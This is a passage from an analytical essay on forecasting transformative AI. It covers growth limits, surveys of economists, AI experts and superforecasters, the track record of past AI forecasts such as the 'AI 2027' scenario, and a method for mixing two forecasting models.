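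With seven years of data, the typical error is 1.6K for a forecast two years ahead, 3.7K for seven years and 9.2K for 21 years. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data, and beyond that point most of the error comes from uncertainty about the trend itself. This is a better reason than Lindy's law to be wary of extending a seven-year record much more than seven years ahead, because it doesn't assume that the observer arrives at a random moment. It also supports extrapolation over shorter periods, if the forecaster gives a range. But Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that showed no clear improvement, and the costs they studied changed far more slowly than METR's horizons, so their results may make AI trends look more reliable than they are.

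### The limits of 2% growth

Steady economic growth is exponential too, and Karnofsky's limit of roughly 80 more centuries comes from compounding it. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years would become

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times as large. Karnofsky points out that our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. Every atom would have to support at least three economies the size of today's. People might find ways to create more value from the same material, but hardly on that scale.

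The duration rule doesn't predict an early end to 2% growth. The American trend is about 156 years old, so the rule gives a 6% chance that it ends within ten years and an even chance that it lasts until 2182. The rule also gives a 2% chance that it lasts another 8,200 years, which is absurdly high. This shows that the rule works badly when a trend's limits are known.

A trend that grows tenfold a year would reach a factor of 10⁷⁰ in 70 years, so a conservative has good reason to expect METR's trend to break long before physical limits end ordinary growth. But at November's rate, AI would need only about 1.7 more years to go from week-long to year-long tasks. The duration rule gives an 18% chance that the trend ends before then if it began in early 2019, and a 37% chance if it began in early 2024. A forecaster can therefore be certain that METR's curve is a sigmoid and still think it more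 likely than not that AI will reach year-long tasks.

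## Deferring to economists, AI researchers and superforecasters

People who cannot judge how long AI's trends will last could adopt the view of those who have studied the subject or have often been right about it, because they are more likely to be right. A newcomer who reads the evidence and disagrees with the specialists has probably missed something. Averaging many specialists' views also helps, because their individual mistakes partly cancel out.

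Deference is safest where experts regularly learn whether they were right, as astronomers do when they predict eclipses. Nobody has that kind of record on transformative AI, so forecasters have to rely on experts in neighbouring subjects. AI researchers know most about what models may soon be able to do, and economists know most about how new technologies affect output and jobs. Superforecasters have the best record of assigning probabilities to events, mostly political ones. Hardly anyone has all three kinds of knowledge that a forecast of transformative AI requires.

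### The 2026 study of economists

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed several groups about the future of the American economy. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), the survey's results are likely to remain "the best set of estimates we have" for some time.

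Participants considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI can handle almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It writes prize-winning books and finishes years of research in months or days.

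AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%.

The table shows each group's median forecasts of annual growth in the late 2040s and of labour force participation in 2050. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6% in January 2025. "AI experts" combines the company employees with the policy researchers.

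| Group | Growth, all things considered | Growth after rapid progress | Participation, all things considered | Participation after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Reports of the study give two figures for growth after rapid progress. The shorter summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), gives the economists' median of 3.5%. The paper's abstract gives around 4% as the forecast of "experts", which seems to mean economists, AI experts and superforecasters together. Averaging those three medians by group size gives 4.2%. Both reported figures are far below the 30% that some writers on transformative AI discuss. Even after rapid progress, the typical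 economist saw only a 10% chance of growth above 7%.

Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labour force participation to AI. Economists expected participation to drop by 7 percentage points after rapid AI progress, from 62% in early 2026 to 55%. After slow progress they expected a drop of 2.8 points, largely because the population is ageing. The 4.2-point difference is 60% of the 7-point drop, or about 11 million people in an adult population of 270 million.

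Schubert called this only a slight decline. Jacob Peacock, a commenter on the essay, replied that participation has stayed between 58% and 67% since measurement began in the 1940s, even as women entered the workforce in large numbers. The decline is substantial by that standard. But more than half of adults would still be working or looking for work twenty years after machines had overtaken people at most tasks, which is surprising enough to need an explanation.

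### What the experts disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues split up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are, and reached the opposite conclusion.

Each participant had given a low, middle and high forecast of growth, both overall and assuming rapid progress. From these figures the researchers estimated each person's full range of expectations for the rapid scenario and for the other two combined. They then pooled everyone's distributions and divided the total variance into four parts. For the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, the parts were:

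| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists' uncertainty. Disagreement between economists accounts for 16.4%, nearly all of it about growth within a given scenario. Marginal Revolution quotes a thread that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI's capabilities, but that figure is the sum of the last two rows, so it mostly measures individual economists' uncertainty and includes very little disagreement.

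The economists disagree about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. This has little effect on their growth forecasts because they expect similar growth whatever AI can do. Their median growth forecasts for the late 2040s were 2.0% after slow progress, 2.8% after moderate progress and 3.5% after rapid progress. These average 2.6% when weighted by the economists' probabilities for each scenario.

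Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part in the study and describes the experience in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), gave very different probabilities in a similar survey: 3% for slow progress, 48% for moderate and 49% for rapid. Combining those with the economists' growth figures raises the average only to 3.1%, while combining the economists' probabilities with the AI experts' growth figures raises it to 3.6%. For anyone who wants to defer on growth, the choice of whose view of AI's economic effects to adopt therefore matters more than the choice of whose view of AI to adopt.

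But the two kinds of disagreement are hard to separate over longer periods. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the later growth forecasts are for the 2040s. Bayesian Investor expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s after either moderate or rapid progress. Another participant might have imagined rapid progress until 2030 and then a halt. The study would count the difference between them as a disagreement about economics, although it is about AI.

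Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have understood the scenarios differently, but they doubt this mattered much. When participants' written explanations departed from the scenarios, they usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress on cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. This is reassuring about the forecasts for 2030, but less so for 2050, because the scenarios leave open how much further progress happens in the twenty years between.

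### Whether economists know enough about AI

Schubert gives two reasons to discount the economists. They may not have fully absorbed how capable AI is in the rapid scenario, and they probably haven't thought much about how AI would affect growth. He doubts they are experts in the way climate scientists are experts on future warming.

Kevin Kuruc, another commenter, replied that the study had recruited economists who were actively working on the effects of AI, but only 24 of the 69 were. Another 43 work on growth and technological change more broadly, and two came from a list of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. A better reply to Schubert is that most of the sample specialises in how earlier technologies affected growth, and forecasting AI's economic effects requires that expertise. In their explanations, the economists cited the decades that passed before electricity, cars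 and personal computers measurably raised productivity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they also mentioned how long it takes to build power stations and data centres, and some pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

Growth economists base this caution on theory as well as historical examples. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces the dispute to "weak links", the tasks that hold up production when everything else gets faster. Suppose building a house takes six months of design and permits followed by six months on site. If AI made the first stage instantaneous, builders could finish twice as many houses a year, but further improvements to that stage wouldn't help. A weak-links model by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti suggests that output would be only about 4% higher by 2040, and that explosive growth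 might become detectable after 2100.

Coey considers the model a reasonable account of past automation but doubts that it will persuade people who expect AI to be different. The model spreads innovation across all tasks, whereas firms would have strong reason to aim research at the tasks holding them back. It also leaves out AI systems that act as extra workers, and it is fitted to more than 40 years of data, most of which predate recent AI. Coey admits that suggesting improvements is much easier than building a better model.

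The economists' knowledge is therefore most useful for the slow and moderate scenarios, in which people still do much of the work and AI resembles earlier technologies. In the rapid scenario, robots can also do physical work, so many of the human weak links disappear. A forecast of 3.5% then depends on other limits, such as regulation, energy and the time it takes to build factories. Economists know about those too, but the record of electricity provides little evidence of how restrictive these limits would be if machines could do most of the building.

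Kuruc also thinks that 3.5% growth is more impressive than it sounds, because without AI, an ageing population and the rising difficulty of finding new ideas might reduce growth to about 1.75% by 2050. Rapid AI progress would then double it. The two official long-range forecasts that Karger and colleagues use for comparison are even lower, at 1.3% and 1.6%. But the economists in the study expected 2.0% growth even with slow AI progress. By their figures, rapid progress raises growth by about three-quarters, which is a large but not transformative effect.

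The survey's design may have made the answers more cautious. Its interface displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that participants may have stayed too close to that data. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 (3%) completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and less often cited than those who did not, though correcting for experience and region made little difference to the results.

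Bayesian Investor suspects that participants anchored on the most obvious base rates. Bayesian Investor's own forecast is growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy about 260 times larger in twenty years, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5% a year. Bayesian Investor argues that human-level AI would act like very rapid population growth, and that the main limit would be how fast factories could build robots. This argument has hardly any data behind it, so someone who distrusts abstract reasoning will prefer the economists' forecast, though that forecast relies heavily on a comparison with earlier technologies.

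Economists' views may be shifting. In April 2026, Semafor cited a New York Times report that economists had mostly been sceptical about AI's effects on employment but were beginning to take possible disruption seriously.

### The June 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. It also found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, so a median can hide much of that disagreement.

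The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 from the panel's experts and 2047 from its superforecasters. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

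Both dates carry a condition. The panellists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median answer was 80% in both groups. They then gave a date on the assumption that this would happen. The typical expert's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about

0.8 × 50% = 40%

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it would reach 62.5% in about 2057. This date is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people, but it means that 2050 is several years too early as a summary of when experts expect AGI. The superforecasters' overall chance by 2047 is likewise about 40%.

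A single office occupation that AI could not master would also delay the milestone, even if AI had already transformed the rest of the economy.

Experts in the same survey also predicted how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture as a technology of the millennium, and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. These add up to a 35% chance of something close to the definition of transformative AI. Yet the experts put the conditional chance of AGI by 2039 at 25%, or about 20% overall. Both answers can be right if AI transforms the world before it can do every office job. The experts may also have been more generous when ranking AI's importance than when dating a precise milestone. A high rank also doesn't imply fast growth, since agriculture took thousands of years to spread.

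### How wording changes the answers

In the AI Impacts survey, the median dates for automating every task and every occupation were 56 years apart, which shows how much forecasts can depend on the question. The gap was even wider in the previous survey, with medians of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Some researchers may have been thinking of jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would want a human to do regardless of what machines could do. Deferring to AI researchers could therefore mean expecting human-level machines either in the 2040s or around the end of the century.

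A subtler problem arises when a survey asks people to predict how others will answer. In 2025, LEAP asked its members what percentage of panellists would choose each of the three scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030. An answer of 20% for rapid progress could mean a one-in-five chance that everyone will agree progress was rapid, or near-certainty that a fifth of the panel will think so. Only the first meaning gives a 20% probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected an error involving this framing in its report and in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The pseudonymous writer titotal published a detailed explanation.

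The study of economists asked for probabilities, but participants had to judge which scenario a panel of experts would choose. They also read that an earlier panel had expected about 22% of its members to choose rapid progress. Their 14% is therefore not quite an independent estimate of what AI will be able to do.

Wording effects are a reason to distrust precise dates more than broad conclusions. Most economists expect modest effects on growth across many differently worded questions, but answers about when AI will reach human level vary much more.

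### Superforecasters and AI company staff

Most of the study's superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency, and the rest had excelled at similar questions online. The questions in both were mainly about politics and resolved within about a year. Some people who work on AI forecasting say that the superforecasters they have met knew little about AI and weren't curious about arguments that it could transform the world. If so, superforecasters may rely on base rates because they cannot assess the technical evidence.

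That evidence is anecdotal, and AI's economic effects depend on regulation, politics and how quickly firms adopt it, as well as technical progress. Few AI researchers have a record of forecasting those other factors. Superforecasters aren't always the more cautious group. In the June panel they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Their record deserves the most weight on questions like those they have been tested on, such as next year's benchmark scores, although they have often underestimated AI there too. It deserves much less weight on growth in 2050, since nobody has shown that skill at short-range political forecasting extends that far.

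AI company staff see new models before the public does and use them every day, but many own shares that will be worth more if investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who already believe in short timelines are also more likely to take these jobs, so agreement among staff is weaker evidence than it looks. Their financial interest is a reason to rely more on what they can demonstrate, such as a model's performance, than on their predictions about the economy, though those predictions may still be right. It is also a stronger reason to discount a chief executive's public statements than an engineer's survey answers.

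In the study, the AI experts gave rapid progress a 16% chance, close to the economists' 14%, and expected growth of 5.3% if it happened. Company leaders who predict a transformation within a few years may therefore be more extreme than their own staff. Bayesian Investor suggests instead that the employees who saw the least effect from AI were the ones willing to spend hours on a survey. Only 30 from a list of 2,209 took part, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

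## How accurate conservative forecasts of AI have been

Some AI forecasts have been badly wrong in each direction. The famous failures of the twentieth century predicted too much too soon, while most of the forecasts scored since 2021 underestimated progress, at least on benchmarks and revenue.

### Predictions that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in 1985 the most successful AI programs were still expert systems. In the late 1950s he and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took nearly forty. Some tasks that people find easy, such as folding a shirt, turned out to be harder for machines than proving theorems in logic. Simon and Newell had already written programs that proved such theorems,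 so it had seemed natural to expect that machines would soon manage the easier tasks too.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters kept placing human-level AI about twenty years away for half a century, which suggests that they had little evidence to go on.

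Self-driving cars are the modern example of a technology arriving later than its developers forecast. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would have access to them within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel in taxi fleets by 2021, but closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Elon Musk expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by 2020. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Test cars had already driven well most of the time for years, but a car with nobody at the wheel also has to handle rare situations, and much of the work went into those.

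The record of AI forecasts supports a weaker conclusion than the one conservatives draw, which is that people who work on AI overestimate it and that anyone who expects human-level AI within twenty years deserves a heavy discount. Until human-level AI exists, events can show that a forecast of its date was too early but not that it was too late, so any list of failed forecasts will contain only early ones, even if most forecasters are too cautious. People also remember bold statements by individuals better than dull surveys. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues knew of 19 surveys on the subject when they wrote *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the earliest from 1972. The aggregate dates were all after 2030, so none has failed yet.

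Expert opinion hasn't always erred towards enthusiasm, either. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 AI researchers who had first answered in 2016. The group's median date for machines that beat people at every task had moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people the change could be chance. GPT-3 came out the following year. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecast date in a later survey moved 13 years earlier in a single year.

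Leaders of AI companies still tend to predict advances too early, but by less than Simon did. Todd thinks that when they expected something within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been pretty accurate.

### Steinhardt's contest

Benchmarks are a fairer test because forecasts can miss in either direction and the results arrive on a known date. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt reported the results of a contest to predict AI scores for the following June on benchmarks including MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of competition problems for school students, and the best system at the time scored about 7%. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine.

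| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The MATH score came from Minerva, a Google model trained on scientific and mathematical text. Google announced it just as the contest period ended. If the announcement had come a few days later, the forecasters would have looked much better, but they would still have been wrong by roughly three years, because they had not expected a score of about 50% until 2025. They overestimated progress on a question about image classifiers, whose resistance to deliberate tampering improved more slowly than they had predicted.

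Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". His median date for AGI moved from about 2060 to about 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In 2021 he had assumed that people in AI were biased towards short timelines and adjusted for it. This typical conservative correction seems to have made his forecast worse.

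### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament held between June and October 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They were rewarded for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

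| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, although the tournament began just as the MATH surprise arrived. The superforecasters did worse on all four questions.

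General pessimism about technology cannot explain why these forecasters underestimated AI progress, because they were far too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Distrusting every forecast of rapid technical progress would have worked for carbon capture but not for AI.

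Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no relation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views about extinction or other long-term risks. Accuracy in the tournament so far is therefore little help in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Early in 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its followers to predict that year's AI results. The 421 respondents were far from conservative, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. On RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, a score of 1 matches a human expert.

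| Benchmark | Best score early in 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good, with one clear overestimate and two underestimates. People who expected human-level machines before 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so accuracy over one year doesn't show whose long-range view is better.

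The respondents did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old. Epoch AI estimates that the figure was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, excluding xAI. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Their forecast was too high on another question. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

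The Forecasting Research Institute's continuing expert panel has also mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reports that most members expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 was 32%, which was higher than most. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026. But Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026.

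The largest error was in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, according to Todd, who had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems, followed in November. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted something similar in July 2025, and Gary Marcus had called his prediction "pure fantasy".

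### How "AI 2027" has fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might become superhuman during 2027. It is among the faster forecasts in the debate, and it contains enough numerical predictions to be graded. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) concluded that the world had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The predictions varied considerably in accuracy. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. AI agents were impressive but unreliable, much as in the scenario.

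Scenario authors who grade themselves have some choice in how they do it. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories, for the fair reason that seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%. They also note that AI's time horizon on coding tasks had kept pace with a typical run of their model, but had grown at only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. The published graph is the fairer standard, because readers saw it.

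In a later regrading, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%. This time it left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had been too fast, and some predictions about computing power, which had mostly been right. China had not merged its AI projects as it did in the scenario. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which had hardly risen on the survey measure the project used.

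The most important quantity in the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research, because the scenario's dramatic events depend on it. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this measure had scored only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they now thought AI had been helping less in April 2025 than they had believed, so their new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their old one for the beginning. This was still an awkward mistake, because they had misjudged the present. By November the measure had reversed. *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying that AI's contribution is five months ahead of the scenario if METR's finding about Anthropic is right.

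One reader of Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* joins a story in which progress continues fairly normally until early 2027 to one in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. The grades so far cover only the period of normal progress, so they are good evidence that its authors can extend trends but weak evidence that AI will suddenly take over most office work.

Another forecast of fast AI progress has a mixed record. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade away.

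### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

While events were progressing more slowly than the scenario, the forecasters who wrote it moved their predicted dates later. The table gives each forecaster's median date for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row is approximate because the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports only that these medians moved about a year and a half earlier.

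| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

When the forecasters published, 2027 was their most likely year, and both men's medians were already later. Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that the forecasters had pushed back a prediction of 2027. These newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a new median or a new model's output, which made the change look larger than it was.

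In July 2025 Lifland moved his forecast later, partly because of corrections to the group's model, and in November he moved it later again because of early results from a new model. In spring 2026 he and Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts earlier because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. The largest change came in November, when Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027.

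A conservative could take these swings as evidence that the group overreacts to a few months of news, as the basketball fans did to early baskets. *Quickly, There's No Time* suggests that many of November's revisions instead corrected a failure to update sooner. Either way, changes of two or three years are small beside Kokotajlo's 80% interval, which at one point stretched past 2050. The group has also revised in both directions, which counts in its favour, because forecasters who always revise the same way could predict their next revision and should already have made it.

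### How many separate mistakes

Many of the forecasts that were too slow missed in closely related ways, so they are weaker evidence against conservative forecasting than their number suggests. A single advance in language models can raise scores in mathematics, coding and reading at once. Epoch AI notes that results on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they measure the same underlying ability.

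The 2022 tournament shows how much this matters. The experts gave the MATH result a probability 2.3 times as high as the superforecasters did. The corresponding ratios for MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad were 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four outcomes were independent, the evidence that the experts understood AI better would be the product:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

If one mistake about the general rate of progress caused all four misses, the likelihood ratio would be between 2 and 4. The true ratio must lie between these extremes, probably nearer the lower one.

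The misses from different years are harder to explain as one mistake. Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated Minerva's results in 2022, the AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue growth in 2025, and the expert panel underestimated the advances of 2026. These were different people, and the later groups could have known about the earlier surprises. It is therefore fair to count a handful of separate errors rather than dozens, nearly all of which came from expecting slower progress than occurred.

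### Jobs and growth

Conservative forecasts look much better on the wider economy. Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far it has had none. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) put American unemployment at 4.0%, although hiring had stalled. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue surprised forecasters, but at $100 billion a year it is about 0.09% of world output, so a forecaster could have been wrong about it by a factor of two and still been right about economic growth.

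But the same success gives little reason to prefer conservative forecasts of growth. People with short timelines also expected ordinary growth until strong AGI arrived, so ordinary growth in 2026 is about as likely on their view as on the conservative one. Lifland, replying to Second Thoughts, thought useful evidence would appear before strong AGI, but worried that people wouldn't change their views because the evidence might not be obvious.

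The evidence about how useful AI is at work is better, and some of it supports the conservatives. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers, who expected AI tools to make them 24% faster but took 19% longer with them. A later METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's estimate for programmers at AI companies in mid-2026 was about a twofold speedup. The company records in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also show task lengths far shorter than *AI 2027* implied.

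The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that models get more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. That exception is large, because customers' spending grew faster that year than even the survey's very bullish respondents expected.

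### Conservative methods and conservative numbers

A conservative method, such as extending the current trend, can produce a radical forecast. In the 2022 tournament, the typical individual was no more accurate than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend of each quantity. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't clearly beat the algorithm.

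An even simpler algorithm, which predicted no change, also beat the individuals, because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. It would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly. The tournament is therefore much better evidence for trusting established trends than for a general expectation that little will happen.

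Later forecasts went wrong in a similar way. Respondents who explained their low forecasts for Cybench often argued that the benchmark was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, since these would suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks. In early 2025 Todd could see that AI had progressed faster since 2024, but didn't know whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, but the faster trend continued, so his forecasts underestimated progress.

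Todd also blames himself for misreading percentages. A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just gone from 2% to 4% is on course for about 8% rather than 6%. Forecasters who add the same number of points each year will greatly underestimate progress while scores are low. Near the top of the scale, forecasters risk overestimating progress instead. They expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to approach the benchmark's ceiling of around 90% in 2025, but scores reached only 81%.

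Extrapolation has failed in other ways too. The MATH benchmark was only months old in 2021, so forecasters had no long trend to extend. Bio Anchors relied on a measured trend that was too slow, and the plateau predicted in February 2026 came from a curve fitted to METR's own data. Simple extrapolation worked best over a year or a few years, when forecasters had an established series and didn't adjust the trend.

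The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.1 to one.

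## Giving weight to unprecedented change

Extending trends has worked well for forecasting AI a year or two ahead, but a trend line doesn't show when the trend will break. Conservative forecasters can allow for a break without predicting one. They keep the trend as their main model, add a second model in which things go very differently, and give each a weight.

### Mixing two models

Suppose that in the first model AI is an ordinary technology, and transformative AI has a 1% chance of arriving each year. In the second, AI increasingly does its own research, and the yearly chance is 10%. A forecaster finds the first model much more believable and gives it 80% of the weight. The chances of arrival within ten years are then

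First model: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Second model: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65.1%

Mixture: 0.8 × 9.6% + 0.2 × 65.1% ≈ 21%

Thirteen of those 21 percentage points come from the model that the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. Someone who used only the likelier model would have said 10%. Sempere mixed models in the same way to discount a long argument, but here the method keeps a forecaster from discounting one completely.

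Evidence changes the weight on each model but not the models themselves. If the forecaster sees evidence that is five times as likely under the second model as under the first, the odds on the second model rise from 20:80 to 100:80, which raises its weight to 56% and the ten-year forecast to about 40%. Ten uneventful years would instead lower its weight to 9% and the forecast for the following ten years to 14%. A forecaster who gave the second model no weight would keep it at zero in either case, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero.

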